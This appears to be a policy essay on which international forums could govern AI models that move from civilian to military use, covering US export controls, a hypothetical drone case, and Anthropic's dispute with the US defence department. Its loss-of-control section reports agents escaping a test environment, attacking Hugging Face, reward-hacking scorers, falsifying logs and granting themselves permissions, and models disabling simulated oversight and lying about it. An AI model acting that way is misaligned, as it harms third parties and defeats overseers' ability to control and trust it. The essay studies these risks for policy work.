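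Until 1996 the State Department controlled most strong encryption as a munition. Armies and intelligence services had long been its main users, but by the mid-1990s banks, software companies and online shops also needed it, and foreign firms were selling competing products. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's export-control list, and the department issued the new rules at the end of December. Encryption designed for military use stayed under State Department control.

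Encryption exports remained restricted after the change of department. For two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys, stronger than the 40-bit versions they had mostly been selling abroad, if they committed to developing systems that would let the authorities recover the keys. Commerce lifted most limits on retail encryption only in January 2000, and it kept a technical review. An AI model could likewise move from a military forum to a civilian one and still face the same restrictions for years.

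The transfer's effect on sales is hard to separate from that of the internet's growth in the same period. But the earlier limits did measurable harm to security. Companies had built deliberately weak versions of their security software for export, and many servers still accepted the weak keys long after the law had changed. In 2015, researchers disclosed the Logjam attack and found that it worked against about 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains.

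### Satellites moved to State and back

Commercial communications satellites moved in the opposite direction. The Clinton administration had transferred them to Commerce by 1996. But Chinese rockets carrying US-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate the failures. Members of Congress feared that this help would also improve China's missiles. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that returned the satellites to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999.

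The engineers' advice had caused the alarm, and the rules on defence services would have dealt with it more directly. Congress instead reclassified the satellites and their parts. Under the see-through rule, a European manufacturer that used a small American component now needed US permission to sell the whole satellite. Thales Alenia Space responded by developing a satellite without components subject to US arms rules, and China launched one in 2007.

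In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, US companies estimated that export controls had cost them roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012. The companies had an interest in giving high estimates, but the defence and state departments had reported in 2012 that most commercial communications satellites could move to Commerce's jurisdiction without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress restored the president's power to move them, and most commercial satellites returned there in November 2014, though exports to China remained prohibited.

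The correction took more than 15 years, largely because Congress had written the classification into a statute. If a future AI treaty listed particular kinds of model in its main text, governments might have to amend the treaty to remove one, and those models would probably be obsolete well before the amendment entered into force. An annex that members could revise every year or two would be safer.

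### The entry for model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration added entry 4E091, for AI models, to the Commerce list. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act and a hundred times the example in the IAIO proposal. Commerce exempted unpublished weights if the model was less capable than the best model with published weights.

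The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the changes, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The rule was not formally removed until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so the entry remained in the regulations for about 18 months while Commerce declined to enforce it.

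Officials could have applied this test without knowing who would use the model. A developer knows roughly how much computation its training run has taken, and the figure does not change when an army becomes a customer. That is an advantage over both definitions of "civilian" in the IAIO proposal. But the figure is only a proxy for what the model can do, and a later model may reach the same abilities with less computation. The entry also treated all weights above the threshold as dual-use technology, without trying to separate military from civilian models.

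### The 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without an entry on an export-control list. Fable 5 was for general customers, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a smaller group. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

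Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. and covered every foreign national, including those the company employed in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check customers' nationalities that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

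Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit them. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for concern about such users, but found no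 precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement for every foreign person.

Commerce also had to treat a customer's remote access as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

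Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the department's likely reply that access to a model might amount to a transfer of technology if it lets customers copy the model's abilities. They might do this through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay found the argument weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer who gets answers from Fable 5 likewise has not seen its weights.

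Law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another theory, in which a model's individual answer could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to make a controlled item. This would tie export control more closely to how a model is used, and a recipe for a controlled component is easier to classify than a whole model. But Commerce had restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such controlled items. Officials would also have to classify answers before users asked for them.

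Four House members from both parties asked for the missing standards in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They wanted to know whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and who could restore access. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

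On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was thus available to some customers before Fable 5. Officials may have trusted those customers, but the decision is hard to explain if the export-control list is meant to sort models by how dangerous they are.

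Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, in return for commitments on security and cooperation, but kept the right to reimpose them. Spencer Fane noted that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Foreign governments had no formal part in this. Accascina, a former UN development official, complained that one national administration now decided which populations could use a frontier model. Commodity jurisdiction would not have helped foreign governments, because only the US government can rule on it. The letter did not settle whether the model was military or civilian. Commerce used its dual-use powers because of possible military intelligence users, and nobody had to move the model to the Munitions List.

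### What international forums could borrow

The most useful feature of the US system is probably its default rule, which gives Commerce any item that the Munitions List does not cover, even if Commerce then requires no licence. An international agreement could similarly give the civilian agency every frontier model that a military forum's list did not cover. Delegates could then no longer leave a model's training outside both bodies' jurisdiction by reading their mandates narrowly. They would still need to agree on the military list, but could keep it short.

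A written test would help too, especially one that requires records from the time of development. The release for general-purpose software would be a problem, because nearly every commercial frontier model would qualify. Releasing a screw makes sense because it contributes little to what a missile can do, but a general-purpose model may contribute most of what a targeting system can do. A military forum that copied the US test would lose jurisdiction over the models its members most want to discuss. It would do better to release the model but keep jurisdiction over the military system built around it.

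The third thing to borrow is a single referee who consults both sides and then decides. The US version depends on the government's ability to make its departments accept the result, and politics can still intrude. When BIS (2026) announced new chip rules in November, it said they were written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted this as a sign of a split between agencies. An international referee would have less authority, though it could copy the State Department's practice of deciding which side has jurisdiction without deciding whether the transaction should go ahead.

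### Where the lists stop

Export controls apply to transfers to a foreign country or person. A US company's sale to the US military inside the United States is not an export, so nobody needed a jurisdiction ruling before US Central Command used Claude in Iran. China's army can likewise use a Chinese model without any US official classifying it. A forum that relied on export lists would therefore miss the models that armies get at home, including most of those available to the two leading AI powers.

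Military forums also consider how software is used, which an export classification does not determine. Classifying a program as a munition does not establish whether the officers who used it took feasible precautions before attacking a school. Whether they obeyed the law does not depend on whether they used a listed targeting system or an unlisted spreadsheet.

A model's use can change without any new transfer. An army might buy a model for translation and start ranking targets with it the next day. Regulators have begun to deal with this for chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), under the November 2026 rule a foreign data centre may need a new US authorisation if it starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even though the chips are already installed. Exporters must obtain information about how the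 data centre checks its customers.

A treaty could attach a similar duty to models. A developer that ran the model on its own servers might notice the change, but it would be much less likely to notice if the army held a copy on a classified network, and the army would then have to report the change itself.

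## One model followed from training to military use

This section uses a hypothetical case to compare the forums' texts with each step in a model's development and use, including later changes of use that an export classification does not cover.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose frontier model, tests it and puts it on sale. A year later the defence ministry of its home country signs a contract for it. Contractors fine-tune a copy on classified data, and staff officers use that copy to sift intelligence and propose targets. The ministry then installs a cut-down version on an armed drone that can find and attack vehicles by itself, and the drone destroys an ambulance.

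The example assumes that the home country is a party to the CCW and has endorsed both the 2026 REAIM text and the US declaration. This is generous, since neither the United States nor China signed the REAIM text. The civilian frontier agency in the table has the licensing powers of the proposed IAIO. It is responsible for the company's work up to release, whoever the later customers are, but has no authority over how armies use the model. A text "reaches" a step if it covers the subject, even if it doesn't allow anyone to carry out inspections.

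| Step | Existing texts that reach it | If a civilian frontier agency existed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Resolution 79/325, for scientific assessment; resolution 79/239 only in hindsight, once an army uses the model | The agency too, through licences and required records | Gap in monitoring today, which the agency would fill |
| Evaluation before release | Resolution 79/325, for results the company publishes | The agency too, for dangers to civilians | Gap today; tests of military tasks would still be missing |
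| Public release | Resolution 79/325 | The agency too | Gap in monitoring today, which the agency would fill |
| Defence contract | Resolution 79/239, REAIM, the US declaration | The agency too, for the company's continuing duties | Overlap, with a possible conflict |
| Fine-tuning on classified data | Resolution 79/239, REAIM, the US declaration | Unclear whether the agency would keep any role | Overlap on paper; gap in monitoring |
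| Decision support | Resolution 79/239, REAIM, the US declaration | No change | Overlap in discussion; gap in monitoring and investigation |
| Autonomous drone | The CCW elements, the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, REAIM, the US declaration | No change | Overlap in discussion; gap in monitoring |
| Incident | The military texts, for discussion only; humanitarian law binds the state | The agency too, if the fault lies in the original model and someone reports it | Gap in investigation |

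### From training to release

Nothing military happens during the first three steps, so the military texts apply to the company's work only after the fact, if at all. A civilian frontier agency would help a good deal because it could require the company to keep training records from the start.

It would do less for testing. An agency limited to civilian AI would probably test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, but it would have little reason to test whether the model can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier in a grainy aerial picture. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, noted that evaluations for defence uses were not widespread and urged researchers to develop them. Armies might keep the results secret, for example if a test showed that a model could detect a mobile nuclear launcher's movements.

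### From the contract to the ambulance

The texts begin to overlap when the ministry signs the contract, because the military texts then apply while the agency would still hold the company to its duties as a developer. For instance, a duty to watch for misuse after release could conflict with the ministry's security rules for a classified network.

Fine-tuning then makes the model harder for outsiders to assess. Hickey points out that the data used to fine-tune a model reveals more about the user's purposes than the general data used in the original training. Here, that fine-tuning data is classified from the start. Fine-tuning also makes the company's earlier tests less useful. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that repeated tuning for one setting can make a model perform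 worse in others, even in environments that its training data included. It also describes a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

The CCW elements apply to the drone, but not to the headquarters software as long as a staff officer selects the targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would put both systems in one category. They propose extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning, poses risks specific to AI, and contributes to targeting or to advice on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. This would suit the example, because both systems contain versions of the same model and might make the same mistake about an ambulance. But it would also subject a lot of headquarters software to review. Governments spent years arguing over the word "identify", so they seem unlikely to accept such a broad category soon.

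After the strike, investigators would need the company's training records, the ministry's classified data and the drone's logs. No forum in the table can demand all three, and the military forums cannot demand any of them. The company may also be selling the original model to makers of driverless cars. If the fault was already in that model, those customers need to know, but the army may be the only organisation with evidence of it.

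### Why there is no natural moment for a handover

If governments divide jurisdiction by stage, they need a point where the civilian agency's responsibility ends and a military forum's begins. General-purpose models do not provide one. Two variables from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a political science study of how dual-use technology affects arms control, help explain why. Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy have incorporated the technology.

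Distinguishability determines how much monitoring states need to detect violations. Outsiders have to inspect a weapon more closely if it looks just like its civilian counterpart. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is also more likely to expose an army's weaknesses. A technology is therefore hardest to monitor when it combines low distinguishability with high integration, because states need intrusive inspections but have strong reasons to refuse them.

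Hickey argues that foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, tend to have this combination. He adds that distinguishability varies over a model's development, while integration matters most at deployment. In the example, inspectors could visit during training without learning military secrets, but they could not tell what the model was for. Once the model is on the drone, its purpose is obvious, but the army has strong reasons to keep inspectors away. There is no step in between when the purpose is clear and inspection is still easy.

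Hickey divides the problem into four factors: a model's inputs, its capabilities, the use cases of the system around it, and its deployment. The next table gives his ratings and summarizes his reasons.

| Factor | Component | Distinguishability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low | The same general data serves civilian and military models |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep the details secret, and the model itself is a fairly small file |
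| Inputs | Computing power | Low to medium | Outsiders may detect a large training run but not its purpose |
| Capabilities | Generalisability | Falls as models generalise | One model can do more tasks of both kinds |
| Capabilities | Domain knowledge | Falls as models improve in key fields | Advanced research help can also serve weapons work |
| Capabilities | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows | Other states cannot be sure what the model can do |
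| Use cases | Hardware | High | Military equipment is specialised, and outsiders can watch tests and deployments |
| Use cases | Software | Medium | Whether a system is military depends on the user |
| Use cases | Information environment | Medium | Models make false evidence cheaper but help analysts sort real evidence |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises if civilian and military versions differ more | Outsiders can tell the versions apart |
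| Deployment | Spillover | Falls if civilian advances carry over to armies | A better commercial model also means a stronger army |

These are one researcher's judgements, based on argument rather than measurement, but the contrast between hardware and everything else is convincing. The US missile-defence system Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have done poorly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported a deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it would not have been very effective against Russian missiles. A general-purpose model that can predict a medium-range missile's path may also predict a long-range missile's, so the software sends a less reassuring signal, even though the interceptors would still have their limits.

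Hickey also considers how much work it takes to convert a civilian model to military use. An army has to test it for new tasks, combine it with military equipment and make it work with older systems. The longer this takes, the more time outsiders have to notice. He suggests comparing the percentage gain in civilian capability with the resulting percentage gain in military capability. If the two are almost equal, civilian and military progress are hard to tell apart. In 2024 he thought the ratio of military to civilian gain was low because armies had integrated foundation models only to a very limited extent. That judgement is out of date, since US Central Command has used Claude in a war, but nobody appears to have measured the ratio.

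The four factors also overlap in time. Developers keep fine-tuning a model after customers have started using it, and an army may get a newer version from the company every few months. If the civilian agency handed over the case when the army first signed a contract, it would soon have to examine a new model for the same army. The agency and the military forum would have to share the case for as long as the company kept supplying the army.

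Hickey concludes that limits on weapons platforms are more practical than limits on AI models. He compares platform limits with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, under which inspectors could count missiles and check their serial numbers. An inspector can also count drones, but would struggle to confirm which AI model a drone is running, because its owner can replace the software later. This supports the CCW's focus on the complete weapon, but it doesn't help with fine-tuning or decision support, where there may be no distinctive hardware to count.

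### The case for keeping commercial models out of armies

Governments could try to avoid the handover problem by giving armies separate models. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that security may require this. They believe the debate about dangerous AI has focused too much on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and commercial models can contribute to this work without anyone asking them how to make a weapon.

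Khlaaf and colleagues first argue that the personal data used to train commercial models can also help an army follow people and choose targets. Companies scrape this information about civilians from the web or buy it from data brokers. The paper points to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems that relied on personal data and contributed to a large number of civilian deaths in Gaza. An adversary may also be able to extract some of the training data by questioning a model, so keeping the weights secret is not enough to protect it. Attempts to make a model "unlearn" a person's data can make that data easier to reconstruct.

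They also argue that a commercial model gives an enemy new ways into a military system. Someone could plant misleading pages on the web for a developer to collect as training data. A worker who rates a model's answers during training could deliberately reward bad ones. Others could write prompts that get around the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning would not reliably remove these weaknesses. Military engineers normally expect traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and where it came from. Commercial developers cannot provide this for data collected from much of the internet.

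On this view, a model can pose a military risk from its first day of training, before any ministry has shown interest in it. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend that states require traceability for military AI, restrict the use of personal data in models, and examine whether armies can build their own models without commercial sources. They conclude that military systems may need to be insulated from commercial foundation models altogether.

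The personal-data argument is plausible, but the Israeli examples support only part of it. They show that personal data can feed a target list, but not that a commercial model has supplied the data, since those systems, as the paper acknowledges, were not foundation models. An army that wants the data could also buy it from a broker and get proper records instead of the fragments a model has retained. The argument about attack routes is stronger because it applies even if the army uses the model only for ordinary staff work. An army cannot check the origins of training data if the developer doesn't know them.

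Separate models would be expensive, though. Private companies lead the field, and a ministry starting from scratch would probably get a weaker model for its money. A weaker model may also make more mistakes about targets. Fewer outsiders would test it, whereas millions of civilian users find a commercial model's faults and complain about them. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that an exclusively military model would still sometimes be inaccurate, and that an enemy who could observe its answers might still extract its data.

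Full insulation would make jurisdiction much easier to divide. Each model would have one kind of builder and one kind of user, so the two tests of "civilian" would give the same result. But the civilian agency would then know nothing about the military models, including any that could break into civilian networks. Partial insulation seems better, though someone would still have to classify the uses. Armies could use commercial models for translation and payroll, but not for target selection unless the developer could document how it made them.

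### Anthropic and the US defence department

The dispute over Claude is unusually well documented because it went to court. Its events also came in a different order from those in the hypothetical case. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By March 2025 the defence department was using Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The department did not award Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, until July 2025. A rule that started military jurisdiction at that agreement would have missed the first year or so of military use.

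The version's name would not have been a reliable guide either. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the US government, so staff in civilian departments and the courts could use the national security models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the public health agency's prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust that arrangement for legitimate civilian work.

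Anthropic set the original limits in its usage policy for the defence department's suppliers. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. The company was therefore in no position to report an incident, even though it knew the most about the model's training.

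On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include a clause allowing "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

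The two sides disagreed about whether the company was claiming control over military operations. At a hearing in May, a government lawyer told the appeals court that the company was effectively demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reported. His distinction also makes sense for an international agreement, because states could agree to rule out a type of use without giving a forum any say over a particular attack. But the department had a fair point that a private company is an odd body to make such a rule for an army.

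The courts decided only whether the department had punished Anthropic lawfully. In August, the California court ruled that the department had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier. The Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the designation depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

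The two rulings placed the risk at different stages of the model's life. In California, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access the model after delivery, and the court found it undisputed that the company could not. The Washington majority was also concerned about the design. It noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and found it reasonable to fear that the company might manipulate the design to block work the department considered authorised. On this reasoning, a defence secretary may treat a company's choices during training as a military supply risk, although the international texts mostly leave those choices on the civilian side.

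No international forum appears to have had any part in these decisions. The CCW group met in Geneva in March 2026, the month Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, but it had no power to review a supplier's contract. Mass surveillance of Americans was even further from the forums' reach, because it isn't a weapon and humanitarian law mainly governs armed conflict. The UN's civilian bodies cannot deal with AI for military purposes, and a defence department could say its surveillance is military.

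A civilian agency might have changed the argument without giving Anthropic a veto. If national law had included agency standards that banned a type of use, even by the armed forces, that use would no longer have been "lawful", and the department's own clause would have excluded it. Governments could avoid this by exempting their armed forces, as the United States very likely would have done. The dispute doesn't show how two international forums would behave in a conflict, since it involved only a company and its own government.

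### If the army downloads the model or trains its own

Suppose the company publishes the model's weights and an army downloads them. There is then no contract in which to set limits or demand training records, and the company may never learn that an army is using its model. With the weights, the army can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT, a system from China's army, among military command tools that developers have demonstrated. Chinese military researchers reportedly built it on an early version of Llama, a family of models whose weights the US company Meta publishes.

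In this variant, the civilian agency's last chance to act is at release, because it could not recall the model afterwards. It would have to consider military users before allowing publication, even if its mandate excluded military AI. Resolution 79/239 would cover the army's fine-tuning and use, and the CCW elements would still apply to a drone. But the army might be on another continent from the company and have no legal or commercial connection to it. Outsiders could test the same weights the army started from and publish the results without revealing anyone's secrets, but they would not know what the army had changed.

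If the ministry trains the model itself, the model is military from the start under the builder test, so there is no handover to arrange. There is also no company with commercial customers, no licence application and probably no published test. The military forums could discuss every stage from training to use, but they would be unable to examine the model at any of them.

Outsiders might still notice the training. Hickey suggests that satellites and other sensors could detect a large run's power use, water use and heat. These signs would not show whether the ministry was training a system for weather forecasts or targeting. If the ministry rented a commercial data centre, the IAIO's licensing rules would require the operator to report the job to its national regulator. A ministry could avoid that report by using its own data centre, and a government that wanted to hide the training would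 presumably build one.

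## Loss of control as a risk without a clear forum

In the hypothetical case, the drone destroyed an ambulance while doing the job its operators had given it. A general-purpose model can also go wrong by doing something nobody asked for. This might happen in training, long before an army buys the model, or on a military network without anyone firing a weapon. The severe form of this problem is loss of control, and no forum is clearly responsible for it when the operator is an army.

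*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only at extreme cost, or not at all. A looser usage includes any case where a system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it.

Loss of control becomes more likely if a model is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour tends to conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect substitute for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make them more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal with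 little supervision) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Faults like these are not specific to weapons, so a hospital and an army using the same model could both be exposed to them.

### Two meanings of control

In the CCW talks, "human control" concerns a commander's decision to use force. Delegates want a person to make that decision with enough knowledge of the weapon and the circumstances. The expert group has agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. According to Bruun and colleagues, governments disagree about the legal status of human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross regard it as an implicit requirement of humanitarian law, while the United States calls it useful guidance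 for obeying that law. India and Israel questioned whether the chair's wording made it clear if people must exercise control during design and deployment as well as use.

Loss of control concerns an AI system's own conduct, in any setting. If a commander sends a drone to attack a village without checking who lives there, human control over force has failed, even though the drone did exactly what he told it to do. If a model on a headquarters network falsifies its activity logs against instructions, its operators have begun to lose control of it without any use of force. A loitering munition that rewrote its own target list would be a failure of both kinds.

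The meanings of "loss of control" also overlap when people gradually come to rely too much on software. Bengio and colleagues call this "passive" loss of control and leave it out of their main analysis, which deals with systems that actively undermine oversight. A military example would be an officer who approves every target on a screen without checking it. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, seemed to have something similar in mind in October 2026, when he described AI spreading into early warning, information gathering and reconnaissance. He said it was difficult to tell "at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). UNIDIR's new forum can discuss this problem, and armies can reduce it by training their officers, but such training would do little about a misaligned model, especially one that behaves well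 whenever someone is checking.

### What the military texts contain

Several of the military texts include measures that bear on loss of control, and the 2026 REAIM text mentions it by name.

| Text | Relevant passage | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| CCW draft of December 2025 | States should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, "including through real-time machine learning" | Autonomous weapons |
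| General Assembly resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | Humans must keep control and oversight | Nuclear command, control and communications |
| REAIM, 2026 | Loss of control is one item in a list of risks | Military AI in general |
| US declaration, 2023 | States should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | Military AI in general |

None of these passages would help much with the headquarters model that falsifies its logs. The model is not a weapon, so the CCW draft does not apply, and it is probably not part of nuclear command. The US declaration comes closest to covering it, but an officer can switch off a system only after noticing that it is misbehaving. REAIM's endorsers recognise the risk and recommend a way to report incidents, but they have no international body to report to.

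Humanitarian law does not fill the gap either, because its main rules concern attacks and this model has not attacked anyone. A weapons review happens earlier, but only if lawyers treat the model as a weapon or a means of warfare. The CCW draft's references to design and development might have let negotiators deal with misbehaviour in training, but they removed those references in September 2026. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that, outside the CCW, armies have no binding international standards for designing, validating or deploying AI. Delegates could still discuss the headquarters model under General Assembly resolution 79/239, which covers the whole life cycle of military AI, but they could not examine the model itself.

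### What the two scientific reports found

Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for loss of control: a system can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. These conditions are the same whether a company or an army owns the system. An AI agent authorised to act on an air-defence network, for example, would have dangerous permissions in a highly critical environment.

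The report covers general-purpose AI and "emerging risks" at the frontier of its capabilities, and its statement of scope does not distinguish between civilian and military systems. It can therefore discuss a risk that both sides share. However, it makes no specific policy recommendations, and its writers have no right to inspect anything.

The February 2026 report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and agents lost track of longer tasks. The report described deep disagreement among experts about the future. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring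 will stop it in time.

All this rested on evidence published before December 2025, and such evidence goes out of date quickly. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.

The Panel released that report on 1 July 2026. Its members found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. They were also sceptical of human review, a common remedy, because placing a reviewer at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the result. They considered institutions designed to oversee static models unsuited to agents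 that can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop".

Armies could use all of these findings, but the Panel's terms of reference barred it from addressing military AI. It excluded even malicious uses of chemistry and biology where they concern the military domain, and its discussion of such misuse refers to private or non-state actors. Defence ministries therefore have to work out for themselves what the Panel's conclusions mean for classified networks.

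The Panel will return to the subject. It plans shorter thematic briefs, and the United Nations (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. Other scientists also regard measuring this risk as unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in the same month as the Panel's report, has a separate section on assessing it.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

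Within days of the Panel's report, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a cyber security benchmark, without enabling internet access or allowing them to communicate with one another. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. By 10 July they had found a way into Hugging Face. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which let them run their own code on several of the company's servers.

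Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and that the agents pursued goals together that they could not have achieved individually.

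The agents' goals seem to have been rather mundane. OpenAI first reported that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. The later investigation described several projects to trick the software that scored their answers. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress traced the incident to about 200 impossible tasks, which the agents tried to get around instead of failing. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score without doing the intended work. The agents also found ways to falsify or delete records of their activity. No person had told them to attack anyone, and OpenAI acknowledged that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

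Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could investigate and change its safeguards afterwards, so the incident was not the nearly irreversible kind that Bengio and colleagues describe. But hundreds of agents acted outside their operators' control for several days, which fits the looser definition. The attack also makes the February assessment less reassuring, because the agents combined planning, coordination and evasion of oversight outside the laboratory and damaged another company's systems.

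The case was extreme but not isolated. METR had documented 44 incidents in May 2026 in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents broke out of test environments, some gave themselves permissions they should not have had, and some made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic had reported agents that escaped a closed test environment to cheat on their tasks. Four companies had supplied METR with their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. The collection covers only AI companies, so it does not show how often armies have similar problems.

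### If a defence ministry had run the agents

Suppose a defence ministry had given the same agents the same tests on its own computers, and they had broken into the same company. The CCW group would have had no basis to act, because the agents were not part of a weapon. Delegates to the General Assembly's exchanges on military AI could have discussed the incident if another meeting was scheduled, but they could not have asked for the agents' messages.

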